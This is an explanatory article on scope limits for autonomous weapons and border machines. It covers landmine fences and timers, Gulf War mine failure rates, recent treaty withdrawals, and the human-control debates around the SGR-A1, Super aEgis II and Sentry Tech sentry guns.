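# Scope limits on autonomous border-control and defence machines

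## What a scope limit is and how it can fail

Armies and border agencies use machines that watch, track and sometimes shoot with little or no human help at the moment of action. Examples include landmines, guns that shoot down missiles heading for a warship, munitions that circle over an area until they detect a radar, and unarmed camera towers that pick out people crossing a border. Any of these machines can harm people nobody meant to harm, and the usual precaution is to confine them, for example to one strip of land or one kind of target. A scope limit is a restriction on where, when, against what, how often or for which task a machine may act.

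Many of these machines are autonomous weapon systems. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, defines them as weapons that select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. An engagement is one use of force against one selected target. After activation, sensor readings such as heat, movement, shape, speed, weight or a radio signal trigger the force. The set of readings that the machine treats as a target is its target profile. These weapons don't require artificial intelligence. Schraagen points out in *Bounded Autonomy* that the Phalanx and Goalkeeper guns, which defend ships at close range, date from the 1970s and don't use it.

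### Five kinds of limit

An invented example has all five limits. An army builds a gun tower beside a border, where two fences enclose a strip of farmland. The gun may fire only into the strip, which is a limit of place. It disarms itself after thirty days, which is a limit of time. It may fire at armoured vehicles but not at people on foot or ordinary traffic, which is a limit on the type of target. Its magazine allows ten engagements before a soldier has to climb up and reload, which is a limit on number. The fifth limit is on its task, which is to stop armoured vehicles that cross, so the police may not use its cameras to follow smugglers or watch the village.

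*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, groups restrictions of this sort as controls on the weapon's "parameters of use". It also describes two other groups of controls. The first group changes the surroundings, using fences, warning signs, and zones closed to civilian ships and aircraft. These measures restrict people instead of the machine, but they too reduce the risk of harm by keeping the two apart. The second group allows a person to watch the machine and intervene.

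Each kind of limit can be built into the machine's hardware or software, or imposed by an institution through orders, laws or contracts.

| Limit | In hardware | In software | In an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | A fixed mount and a short range | A geofence | An order to keep a patrol robot east of a road |
| Time | Fuel or a battery that runs out | A timer that disarms the weapon | A permit that lapses after thirty days |
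| Type of target | A fuse that only a vehicle's weight sets off | A target profile with a minimum speed | Rules that forbid firing at people |
| Number | A magazine of ten rounds | A counter that locks the trigger after three engagements | An order to stop and report after each one |
| Task | A camera tower with no weapon | Face recognition switched off | A contract that bars use by other agencies |

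Scope limits differ in what has to go wrong for them to fail. A gun on a fixed mount stays where it is whatever its computer does. A geofence is a boundary stored as coordinates, which software compares with the machine's estimated position, so it can be no more accurate than that estimate. A geofence can be enforced by a guard, a mechanism that checks the machine's actions against its limit and blocks any that would break it. An order works only as long as people obey it, and whoever issued it can usually withdraw it.

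A single weapon can combine software and hardware limits. The Harpy is an Israeli munition that circles in search of enemy radars and dives into the one it finds. According to Federico Borsari of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), it will attack only within a holding area and a band of radio frequencies that a person has chosen beforehand. Those limits are set in software, while its fuel is a hardware limit on flight time. Borsari puts that time at up to nine hours, while Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, gave a little over two and a half, perhaps for an earlier version. The Harpy can also attack only once, because it destroys itself in the attack.

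A limit set in software can still be easy to change. Schraagen notes that on close-in guns such as Phalanx, the operators themselves set the minimum and maximum values for an incoming object's speed and angle of approach. The target profile is therefore only as secure as the rule about who may change those settings.

### Human authorisation and human supervision

A person can also act as a limit, in two ways. Under human authorisation, often called having a human "in the loop", a person must approve each engagement before it happens, so the machine does nothing if nobody answers. Under human supervision, or a human "on the loop", the machine fires unless a person stops it in time.

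Boulanin and colleagues make finer distinctions, based on a scheme by Daniele Amoroso and others. A person may think about the target before starting any use of force, choose from a list that the machine has drawn up, approve a target that the machine has selected, or only hold a veto while the machine selects and attacks. The middle two count as human control only if the person really deliberates. If the person approves targets without deliberating, the study argues, the weapon is an autonomous one presented as remote-controlled. A good reason to worry about this is automation bias, which is described in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* by ICRAC, a group of academics and engineers that campaigns for robot arms control. Operators come to trust what the computer proposes and stop looking for contrary evidence. A ranked list makes this worse, because people short of time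 tend to accept the target at the top.

A simpler weakness of supervision is delay. The signal can take anywhere from milliseconds to minutes to travel, according to Boulanin and colleagues, and the operator needs time to notice a problem and decide what to do. If the gun in the border tower fired once every two seconds and its supervisor needed twenty seconds to reach the switch, the gun would empty its magazine before the supervisor could stop it. Scharre gives the example of a self-driving car, where a steering wheel and brake help an attentive person at low speed but give only an illusion of control at motorway speed in dense traffic. Attention also fades over a long watch, and in war the enemy may jam the link, so that the supervisor cannot veto the machine's actions. Jamming also blocks approvals, but a machine that needs approval should not act without it.

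Scharre's case for keeping a person involved still holds despite these objections, because it does not depend on the person preventing every error. The operator may approve one bad target but can refuse the next after seeing the result. This can stop a faulty machine from repeating the same mistake until it runs out of ammunition.

### Three ways of failing

A machine with a scope limit can threaten more people than its designers intended if it acts outside its boundary, if it attacks the wrong people inside the boundary, or if its owner redraws the boundary.

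Acting outside the boundary is the most obviously mechanical failure. This can happen when a drone's estimate of its position drifts, an enemy transmits a false navigation signal, or a timer fails to run down. Testing catches many such faults but not all, because nobody can try every combination of software and surroundings. Scharre recounts how eight American F-22 fighters, on their first deployment to the Pacific, suffered a total computer failure as they crossed the international date line. Everyone knew about the line, but the tests had not revealed how the software would behave when the aircraft crossed it.

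A machine can also stay within its boundary and still attack protected persons, meaning people whom the law forbids anyone to attack, such as civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. Sometimes the sensors misread an object, but often they read it correctly and the target profile is too crude. The close-in guns that Schraagen describes will destroy a friendly aircraft if its speed and course match the settings. The ICRC gives the harder case of a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands, which may produce much the same readings as a soldier about to shoulder a weapon and shoot. A person can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds, and better sensors do not solve the problem when the difference lies in what a gesture means. Boulanin and colleagues therefore hold that a profile built on technical characteristics is not enough on its own to prevent unlawful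 attacks.

In the remaining kind of failure, the machine works properly but people change where or how it is used. An agency buys a machine for one stretch of border and then moves it to a town, or a government approves a system against missiles and later uses it against vehicles. This is called function creep when it happens gradually and nobody approves the new use as carefully as the old one. It can also happen openly, for reasons that seem compelling at the time, as when an army under attack widens a firing zone. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2021) reported military interest in using such weapons against more kinds of target, over larger areas, for longer and with less supervision. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes proposals to extend autonomous targeting from tightly constrained air defence to ground operations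 and cities. The new systems learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and ARI warns that their behaviour is not reliably predictable outside the conditions of their training. Widening a scope limit may therefore bring more people within the machine's reach and put it where it is more likely to misjudge them.

The landmines, sentry guns, air defences, drones and surveillance towers in the cases that follow each face these three tests.

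### An upper bound on wrongful engagements

Some arithmetic shows how the limits combine. Let N be the number of shots the machine carries, r the rate at which protected persons come within its reach, T the time for which it is active, and q the chance that it wrongly engages each of them. Then

expected wrongful engagements ≤ the smaller of N and r × T × q.

Each wrongful engagement uses at least one shot, so there can never be more than N wrongful engagements, however badly the machine performs. An average of r × T protected persons come within reach while the machine is active. If it wrongly engages each with probability q, the average number of wrongful engagements would be r × T × q with unlimited ammunition, and running out can only lower that figure. The expected number is therefore at most the smaller of N and r × T × q.

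Most limits act on one of the four variables. A limit on place lowers r, as does a fence that keeps people out. A timer lowers T, and a small magazine lowers N. A narrow target profile lowers q, as does human authorisation if the person is paying attention. A task limit doesn't correspond to a single variable, because a new task tends to change several at once.

In the border tower example, with invented numbers, five farmers a day drive tractors through the strip, the gun is active for thirty days, and it has a 2 per cent chance of misclassifying each tractor as an armoured vehicle and firing. So r × T × q is 5 × 30 × 0.02, or 3. The magazine holds ten shots, so the bound is the smaller number, 3.

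Now the army redraws the firing zone to include a road that 200 people use each day. The gun is unchanged, but r × T × q is now 200 × 30 × 0.02, or 120. The ammunition cap holds the bound at 10, which is still more than three times the old figure of 3. At four wrongful engagements a day, the gun could be expected to reach the cap on the third day. To bring the bound back to 3 without changing the magazine, the army would have to cut the active period from thirty days to eighteen hours or make the gun forty times less likely to err.

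Another advantage of the cap is that it does not depend on an estimate, since anyone can count the rounds in a magazine. The value of r is a guess about other people's movements. The value of q is even less reliable, because tests cannot cover every condition and an enemy may be working to raise it. If the true q were ten times the tested one, the original 3 would become 30, and the cap would again hold the bound at 10.

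Errors may also occur together. Suppose the 2 per cent is the chance that a single software fault is present all month and makes the gun fire at every tractor. With unlimited ammunition, the expected number of wrongful engagements is still 3, but there is now a 98 per cent chance of none and a 2 per cent chance of 150. The magazine limits that worst case to 10.

The bound assumes that N is the total for the whole period, including reloads, that the average rate r and chance q hold for the place where the machine is, and that each passage through the zone leads to at most one wrongful engagement. Most importantly, the bound counts engagements, and one engagement may harm several people. Firing on a minibus, for example, is one engagement but might cause a dozen casualties. The bound also leaves out bystanders hurt when the machine attacks a lawful target.

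Scharre's idea of "damage potential" fills part of this gap. It is the damage that a failing machine could do before a person is able to correct it, and it depends on the weapon's power, how long correction takes, how fast the weapon engages targets, how much ammunition it carries and the area it can reach. Scharre compares anti-radar weapons that could all share the same seeker and targeting software. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator already has reason to suspect, so a faulty seeker has little time to find anything else. A faulty Harpy can search a wide area for hours, but can hit at most one wrong target. A hypothetical drone that carried several missiles and needed no approval to fire could go on hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

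He also warns that identical machines share identical faults, whereas thousands of people seldom make the same mistake at once. A commander must therefore add up the damage potential of every copy in service. Fifty border towers limited to ten shots each have a combined cap of 500, and one bad software update could lead to all 500 being fired wrongly in the same week.

A small magazine can leave a weapon with too few shots for its task. A gun with three rounds cannot stop a salvo of rockets, and a tower that has wasted its ten shots on tractors cannot stop the armoured column it was built for. Armies that need many shots therefore have to rely on the other variables, above all on keeping r close to zero.

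### Why the Red Cross wants limits on duration, area and scale

The ICRC derives much the same limits from the law of armed conflict, which requires people to judge for each attack whether the target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly whom or what it will strike, or when or where. In the ICRC's reading, the commander can therefore meet that duty only by judging in advance every strike that might follow, across the whole area and period of operation, allowing for foreseeable changes. Nobody can do this for a weapon that roams a city for a week. It becomes feasible when the period is short, the area small and the strikes few, because few things can then happen that the commander has not considered. The ICRC wants states to write such limits into a treaty.

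Borsari is less worried about the Harpy. He calls its behaviour predictable because a person has fixed its area, frequency band and rules, although he grants that a risk to bystanders remains. He also thinks that armies are likely to use such weapons only narrowly, and that this weakens some of the arguments for an outright ban. The two positions are closer than they look, because someone who launches a Harpy knows the rule it will follow but cannot know which radar will be transmitting in the area two hours later, or who will be standing beside it. That uncertainty is what matters to the people on the ground, and a shorter flight or a smaller area reduces it.

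According to the ICRC, armies already mostly keep to such limits. They use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers. Many of these weapons cannot move, and almost all have a human supervisor. Mines are the major exception. Armies have used them with far fewer restrictions, and the ICRC calls the humanitarian consequences unacceptable.

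## Landmines limited by fences and timers

A landmine is the simplest automatic border-defence machine. It has one sensor, often a pressure plate or a tripwire, and it stays in place. An anti-personnel mine, meant for people rather than vehicles, cannot distinguish between a soldier, a smuggler and a child looking for firewood. In the bound on wrongful engagements, q is close to 1 for any protected person who steps on a mine. N is the number of mines in the field, because each explodes only once. T can run to years, because a buried mine needs neither fuel nor a crew. An army that wants to spare civilians therefore has to keep them away from the mines or make the mines stop working.

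The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), usually known as Amended Protocol II, regulates both fencing and timers. It is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons thought to cause needless suffering or to strike indiscriminately. An army that lays anti-personnel mines by hand may use either method. If it scatters them from aircraft, rockets or artillery, it usually cannot fence the area first, and the mines must have timers.

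### Fences that soldiers must watch

Hand-laid mines without timers are lawful only inside a marked perimeter, with one exception. A fence or other barrier must keep civilians out, soldiers must monitor the area, and the marking must be durable and visible to anyone about to enter. The signs must be red or orange with a yellow reflecting border. The army must record the minefield's location, measured from at least two reference points, and either clear the area before leaving or hand it to another state's forces, who take over both the protection and the clearance. The exception is for mines that throw fragments in one direction, which an army may use unfenced for up to 72 hours if the unit that placed them stays close by and soldiers keep civilians away.

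The fence limits the mines to one place only while somebody guards and repairs it. Under Article 5, an army no longer has to guard or clear the area if enemy action drives it out and it cannot comply. Its duties resume if it retakes the ground, and until then the force that took over must protect civilians "to the maximum extent feasible". An army lays a border minefield where it expects an invader to arrive, so it is most likely to lose control of the fence in the war for which it laid the mines.

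### Timers with a battery as back-up

A self-destruction mechanism blows the mine up after a set period. *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO) on American mines in the 1991 Gulf War, gives the usual settings as 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The mines start to explode at 80 per cent of the set time, so a four-hour mine may go off after three hours and twelve minutes.

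Self-deactivation is a back-up in case a mine's self-destruct circuit does not work at the right moment. It only requires a part that the mine needs, such as its battery, to run down permanently. If the battery dies too early, the mine fails to blow itself up, but its electronic trigger should also stop working. Negotiators have since carried the idea of self-deactivation into the UN text on autonomous weapons.

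Under the Technical Annex to Amended Protocol II, no more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days of emplacement. Self-destruction and back-up self-deactivation together must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still functions as a mine after 120 days.

If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, at most 1,000 may remain after 30 days, and at most 10 may still work after 120. If 1,000 do remain, the back-up has to disable at least 990 of them, or 99 per cent.

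A mine-day is one working mine on one day. Over ten years, 10,000 mines without timers would add up to 36.5 million mine-days if nobody cleared or triggered any. Timers that only just met the limits would cut that total by almost 99 per cent, to at most about 425,000: 300,000 in the first thirty days, 90,000 in the next ninety, and some 35,000 from the ten mines that never stopped working.

Timers reduce the work of clearance much less than they reduce the number of working mines. After 120 days, the number of working mines has fallen a thousandfold, but up to 1,000 mines, a tenth of the original number, may still lie on the ground. A deminer cannot tell by looking which ten of them work. The US Army's field manual, as GAO quotes it, instructs soldiers to treat any mine found after its time has run out as unexploded ordnance.

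### What American mines did in Kuwait

Both figures in the Annex are design standards, and the Protocol does not require anyone to count failures after a battle. One such count comes from the Gulf War, in which American forces used 117,634 mines, all with timers. Most were Gators, which aircraft drop in mixed loads of anti-tank and anti-personnel mines. The Pentagon told the auditors that 99.99 per cent of its mines self-destruct, which would mean about 12 failures. A contractor that cleared one of seven sectors in Kuwait reported 1,977 failures.

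The Department of Defense rejected the audit as resting on "assertions" and called the contractor's data unreliable. Some of the data is odd, since the contractor listed 746 duds of an artillery-fired anti-tank mine of which the Marines had reported firing only 432. But even without the artillery-fired mines, 1,046 Gators failed out of 116,770 dropped, or 0.9 per cent, which is about ninety times the claimed rate. That count of failures covers a single sector, although aircraft also dropped Gators elsewhere in Kuwait and in Iraq. The rate would be lower if, as some Pentagon experts speculated, the forces had used many thousands more mines than they recorded. GAO replied that the department had supplied no alternative figures and had relied on the same contractor's data in its own study.

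The anti-personnel Gators did worse than the anti-tank ones. The contractor found 841 of the 27,535 dropped, or about 3 per cent, which is far above the Pentagon's claim but within the 10 per cent that the Protocol, written five years later, would allow. The Protocol would also have allowed about 28 of the 27,535 to still work after 120 days, but nobody reported how many of the 841 did. A mine with a flat battery still contains its explosive, and the clearance teams treated all 841 as dangerous. They also told the auditors that Gators appeared to be exploding by themselves more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the heat.

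GAO collected other failure rates, which vary by a factor of a thousand. The table applies them to a field of 10,000 mines.

| Basis | Rate of failure | Failures in 10,000 mines |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's claim | 0.01% | 1 |
| Anti-personnel Gators found in one Kuwaiti sector | about 3% | about 305 |
| US Army field manual, 1998 | 2–5% | 200–500 |
| US Army study of artillery-fired anti-tank mines, 2000 | over 7% or over 10%, depending on the fuse | over 700 or over 1,000 |
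| Limit in Amended Protocol II after 30 days | 10% | 1,000 |

These rates do not all measure the same thing, because some duds never armed and are less dangerous. In a test of 564 Volcano mines, 66 failed, but the testers classed only one as a dud that could still explode and 24 as harmless. Even so, differences in definition alone cannot explain the wide gap between the claim and the other figures.

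Ground conditions are a likelier reason. The Pentagon based its confidence on tests of almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground over fourteen years, in which none stayed live. Army manuals warn that the same mines become less reliable on sand, snow, slopes, vegetation and hard surfaces. Between 5 and 15 per cent of scattered mines come to rest on their edges. According to the Pentagon, all American mines since 1970 have also shared one design for self-destruction and self-deactivation, so a weakness in that design could appear in every minefield at once.

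Timothy Connolly, a former Pentagon official, told Human Rights Watch in the 1990s that many of the officers who would have had to walk through these minefields had privately rejected scatterable mines. They said they would never use them in their own area because they would not risk their soldiers' lives on the timers. The Pentagon's public claims nevertheless became stronger. The Washington Times (2020) reported an official figure of 6 chances in a million that an anti-personnel mine would stay active beyond its set period. At that rate, about one mine would stay live for every seventeen fields of 10,000 mines, on average.

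### Lost records and returning civilians

Fencing off a minefield requires knowing where the mines are. An American after-action report cited by GAO describes more than 35 Gator missions that the Air Force flew without recording them. During the ground offensive, American units found themselves inside Gator minefields they had not known about. The services attributed none of their casualties to American mines, although they could not identify every mine that had hurt someone. Blowing sand also made existing records less reliable, as Marines found that it buried mines on the surface and uncovered buried ones.

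Warring parties may also lose or withhold minefield records. Amended Protocol II requires them to share these records once active fighting stops, but lets a party withhold some while either side's forces remain on the other's territory. Civilians may start returning before those forces leave.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of campaigning groups, publishes a global count of casualties each year in the *Landmine Monitor*. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), the 2026 edition records at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020. The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет*, a Russian-language news report, divides the total into 1,955 dead, 4,930 injured and 44 whose fate is unknown. Civilians made up 84 per cent of the victims whose status was known, and half of the civilians whose age was known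 were children.

Myanmar, where a civil war continues, had the most casualties, with 1,891. Syria followed with 1,602, up by more than half in a year. Its war had largely ended, but *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that civilians were going home after the fall of the Assad government. Old mines and shells there were still active. A fence or timer that protected people during the fighting is of little use if it fails before they return.

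These figures cannot show how well the Protocol's limits work, because they also include casualties from shells, cluster munitions and other explosive remnants. Improvised mines set off by their victims caused 1,530 casualties, more than any other type of device, according to Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says*. Armed groups that build such mines seldom have the means to fit a reliable timer or a reason to maintain a fence.

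### The Ottawa Convention's case for a ban

The Ottawa Convention of 1997, also called the Mine Ban Treaty, forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, with no exception for mines that are fenced in or have timers. Members must also destroy their stocks and clear mined land. The preamble, reprinted in National Academies Press' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*, justifies the ban on the grounds that the mines were killing or maiming hundreds of people a week, mostly civilians, and went on doing harm for years after they were laid. The treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines, as *Legality and Reality* (2026), a brief from the Estonian think tank ICDS, points out.

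Supporters of limits can reply that a good timer removes almost all the danger, as the 10,000-mine calculation suggests, and that a ban gives up a useful weapon to avoid the risk from the last ten mines. This assumes that timers work as well in sand and snow as on a test range, and that armies will choose them over cheaper mines behind a fence. A ban does not depend on either assumption, and it is easier to check because inspectors can count the mines in a depot but cannot watch every fence along a front.

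The ban has a strong record among the states that joined it. By Human Rights Watch's 2026 count, 94 countries had finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all, and 32 had cleared all their known minefields. The ban treaty has 162 members, while the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*, the official treaty record, lists 106 parties to Amended Protocol II. But China, Russia and the United States never joined the ban, and their absence has become the main argument against it for Russia's neighbours.

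### Five states leave the treaty

The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland unanimously recommended withdrawing from the landmine treaty because of the military threat from Russia, in a joint statement quoted in Counter-IED Report's *Poland and Baltic states want to exit landmine treaty*. Finland followed. A withdrawal takes effect six months after a state submits it, unless the state is then at war. Based on the submission dates in Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025), the three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026.

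Poland intends to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from its own manufacturers, and officials have raised the possibility of laying them along its borders, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028. The mines would be part of a wider effort to fortify the same borders.

All five states still belong to Amended Protocol II, so its rules on fences and timers are now the main legal safeguard on these mines. If Poland laid all 15 million mines with timers that only just met the protocol's standard, up to 1.5 million would fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and up to 15,000 would still work after 120 days. If it laid them behind fences, it would not need timers, and an invasion could release it from the duty to guard them.

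Tamar Gabelnick, the ICBL's director, doubts that the mines would help. In remarks reported by The Insider, she says that governments want to show their voters that they are doing something, and asks how a mine could stop a drone. Mines cannot stop drones, but an invader who wants to hold territory must still bring people across the ground, and mines can slow them down. They work poorly if nobody is watching them. An Army document that GAO quotes warns that an undisturbed enemy could quickly breach a field of scattered mines. GAO's auditors also found no evidence that the nearly 118,000 mines used in the Gulf War had killed an enemy soldier, destroyed a vehicle or restricted a manoeuvre, though the surviving records were patchy. A border minefield therefore frees fewer soldiers for other duties than it might seem to, because some must stay to cover it with fire.

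Ukraine shows how hard it is to keep any limit during an invasion. It could not withdraw from the Mine Ban Treaty while at war, so in July 2025 it announced it was suspending the treaty. Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that the other members rejected this because the treaty has no provision for suspension. Human Rights Watch says that Ukraine has since made and used new anti-personnel mines, including drone-delivered types.

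### American policy keeps the timer

The United States has relied on timers instead of a ban, though it has repeatedly reversed its policy. In 2022 the Biden administration pledged not to develop, produce or acquire anti-personnel mines. Two years later it sent some to Ukraine, and agreed to a second batch twelve days after the first, according to the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*.

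Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, revoked the rules implementing that policy on 2 December 2025. His memorandum (Department of War, 2025) ordered a review within 90 days and set interim rules until he signs a new policy. American forces may use only mines that self-destruct within 30 days and have a back-up that deactivates them. This requirement goes further than the Protocol's because it also covers anti-vehicle mines and hand-laid mines inside a fence. But the interim rules contain no express geographic limits, which leaves combatant commanders, who lead American forces in a region, to decide where mines may be used. They may authorise mines in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances and notify the secretary afterwards.

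American mines may already have been used under these rules. CBS News reported that during the war with Iran in 2026, three weapons experts consulted by the investigative group Bellingcat identified munitions in Iranian state media pictures as anti-tank Gator mines. US Central Command declined to comment. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch warned that vehicles other than tanks could set the mines off. The farmers' tractors in the border tower example might do the same.

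The interim rules also allow the services to buy weapons that a person can switch on when a threat appears and off when it passes. Officers had asked for such a switch in their reports on the Gulf War, partly so that friendly troops could cross a minefield safely.

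## Sentry guns on the Korean and Gaza borders

A sentry gun is a turret with cameras that detects and follows people on its own. Unlike a minefield, even one that can be switched off, it shows soldiers who is crossing the ground it covers. In reported use, a soldier at a screen decides whether to fire. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists only three models: the SGR-A1 and the Super aEgis II from South Korea, and Sentry Tech from Israel. Both countries began developing them to guard borders.

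### How the guns detect and challenge people

A team under Samsung Techwin built the SGR-A1. Velez-Green (2015), in *The South Korean Sentry*, describes three low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, and software that can spot a person up to two miles away by day and one mile at night. Its light machine gun has a range of 800 metres, and Army Technology reports that the SGR-A1 can also fire a 40 mm grenade launcher. When the sensors detect someone, the gun alerts a command centre and can broadcast a warning. According to Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*, the person must then speak an access code. SIPRI reports that each gun needs at least two people, an operator and a commander.

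The gun's view extends much farther than its firing range, so its operators have time to think. Someone walking at 5 kilometres an hour would take almost half an hour to get from the limit of its view to the edge of its firing range by day, and about ten minutes at night. Hills and trees would shorten these times. Even so, crews of air defence guns may have only seconds, and they make mistakes under far more pressure.

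The Super aEgis II, from the South Korean company DODAAM, usually carries a heavier 12.7 mm machine gun. DODAAM claims that it can lock on to a person 3 kilometres away by day and 2.2 kilometres away at night, and that it can sense explosives under outer clothing. The company designed it to do everything without an operator, including questioning and warning anyone it found. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM gave it three modes. In the human authorisation mode, an operator enters a password to unlock the gun and then gives the command to shoot. The other two modes are human supervision and firing without supervision. According to DODAAM, all its customers had chosen human authorisation by the time of SIPRI's survey.

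Sentry Tech, which the Israeli army calls Roeh-Yoreh ("sees-fires"), is a row of gun towers along the Gaza fence. Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* describes observers in a command centre who activate the guns. When they detect an intruder, one of them opens the top of the tower and raises the gun, according to *FemBots Roam The Desert* (2010), from the military commentary site StrategyPage. Some towers have a 12.7 mm gun with a range of 2,000 metres, and others have a 7.62 mm gun with a range of 800 metres. The soldier fires by remote control but must first check the target through the weapon's own camera, according to Maya Brehm's *Defending the Boundary* (2017), a legal study for the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights.

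Most of the range and recognition figures come from the makers or from people repeating them, and field trials have not always gone well. StrategyPage's *Humans 1, Technology 0* (2008) reports that South Korea spent a year testing sensors and armed robots along the border and then halted its plan to replace human guards. The sensors had failed to detect refugees and North Korean troops trying to cross. Two years later the army was trying again, testing the SGR-A1 at a guard post.

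### Did the SGR-A1 have an automatic mode?

Samsung Techwin denied that its sentry gun could fire on its own. The company told Popular Science in 2007 that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button, and a spokesman said in 2010 that the robot could not fire automatically at anything it detected. Human Rights Watch (2012) and SIPRI also describe the gun as firing only when a human gives the command, although Human Rights Watch regards it as a precursor to fully autonomous weapons.

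Velez-Green cites several sources for the opposing view, that the gun had an automatic mode: a report by California Polytechnic State University for the US Office of Naval Research, the roboticist Ronald Arkin, and several news organisations. He also cites Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team and said in 2007 that a human, not the robot, "should" make the final decision to shoot. Velez-Green takes this to imply that the robot could make it. This evidence is thin, since an engineer could say the same about a gun with no automatic mode, and the news reports may have repeated one another. Velez-Green concedes that outsiders cannot be sure. He adds that neither the company nor the government could have admitted to an automatic mode after so much bad publicity about killer robots, so their denials don't settle the question either.

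SIPRI listed the SGR-A1 as already retired in 2017, so the dispute now matters mainly as a warning about the Super aEgis II, which undoubtedly has an automatic mode. It is unclear whether the gun has ever hit anyone in that mode. StrategyPage (2020) reports that DODAAM and the South Korean military tested it extensively, and that the company can alter most of the safety features if a customer asks. Human authorisation is therefore a setting on this weapon, and an army that no longer wanted it could change it without replacing any hardware. Brehm notes that DODAAM's engineers regarded the need for a human as "a temporary state".

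Reports also disagree about where the Korean guns stood. Velez-Green writes that several SGR-A1s were reportedly operating in the Demilitarized Zone, a strip about four kilometres wide between the two Koreas, and Brehm places the Super aEgis II there too. SIPRI says neither gun was ever fielded in the zone, because the 1953 armistice bans weapons from it. Army Technology locates the 2010 trial at a guard post "on the southern side" of the zone, which could mean just inside or just outside. Elsewhere, SIPRI reports an experimental deployment of the SGR-A1 in Afghanistan and Iraq, and exports of the Super aEgis II to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where it guards air bases and other important sites.

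### What a fixed mount guarantees

A gun on a fixed mount cannot leave its position, so a village ten kilometres away is safe from it even if the gun's software crashes or an intruder takes over its controls.

The area within reach can still be large. A gun facing outwards from a fence covers a half-circle of about one square kilometre if its range is 800 metres, and more than six if its range is 2,000 metres. Those are the distances at which the gun can usefully aim, and stray bullets fly farther. A fixed mount also doesn't limit the direction of fire. The Super aEgis II can turn through a full circle at 60 degrees a second, so it could turn to face its own side of the border in three seconds. A metal stop on the turntable would prevent this, but DODAAM instead lets the operator set and change the area in which the gun looks for targets.

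The mount does not affect who gets shot inside the half-circle. SIPRI says the three guns recognise people mainly by heat and movement and cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. In the earlier bound on wrongful engagements, the mount lowers r, the rate at which protected persons come within reach, by keeping the gun away from most of them. It does not lower q, the chance of wrongly engaging each one who does come within reach. In automatic mode, q could be close to 1, as it is for a mine, and a machine gun has far more shots.

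### Treating everyone in the zone as an enemy

Samsung's engineers dealt with this by programming the SGR-A1 to identify any human in the DMZ as an enemy. Brehm quotes Yoo as saying, "When you cross the line, you're automatically an enemy." Velez-Green thinks the rule is reasonable in Korea because the zone is mined and otherwise heavily fortified. He writes that it has no civilians and that most refugees from the North avoid it by travelling through China, Laos and Thailand. He overlooks Daeseong-dong, a small South Korean village inside the zone, but he could still argue that anyone who gets within range away from the village is probably a soldier on a mission.

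A few people cross for other reasons. Brehm cites a North Korean soldier who walked over the DMZ in 2015 to defect. StrategyPage (2010) mentions a South Korean criminal who crossed northwards in 2009 to escape arrest, and so would have approached the guns from behind. The same report says that the last two North Korean incursions were in 2006, when the intruders retreated under fire. These are only the cases that made the news, but they point to a weakness in the rule. An empty zone keeps the number of innocent people low, but it does not make a given person in it likely to be hostile, because in quiet years there are few attackers too, and a defector might be the only person the gun detects all year.

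SIPRI reports that DODAAM was working on software to tell friend from foe by their uniforms. Such software might not have protected the North Korean soldier who defected in 2015, because it could have classed him as a foe even as he was defecting. He would also have been unlikely to know an access code.

The SGR-A1 can reportedly recognise surrender if a person raises both arms, and Human Rights Watch published a photograph of a test in which a soldier surrenders. This is an improvement on a mine, but it works only for people who make the expected gesture where the cameras can see it. Someone who is wounded or carrying a child may be unable to raise both arms, or may not have heard or understood the warning. Velez-Green and SIPRI both describe the feature but do not say how often it fails.

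The assumption is much weaker beside Gaza, where people live and work close to the fence. According to the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem, which Brehm cites, the army treated large areas on the Gaza side as no-go zones and allegedly allowed soldiers to shoot at anyone who entered. These zones had no fences or clear markings, reached up to 1,500 metres from the border and took in about 35 per cent of Gaza's farmland. A farmer could enter one by going to work, perhaps without knowing it, and a camera usually cannot show why someone is walking towards a fence. StrategyPage wrote in 2010 that dozens of people had died trying to reach the areas the towers guarded, and described all of them as terrorists.

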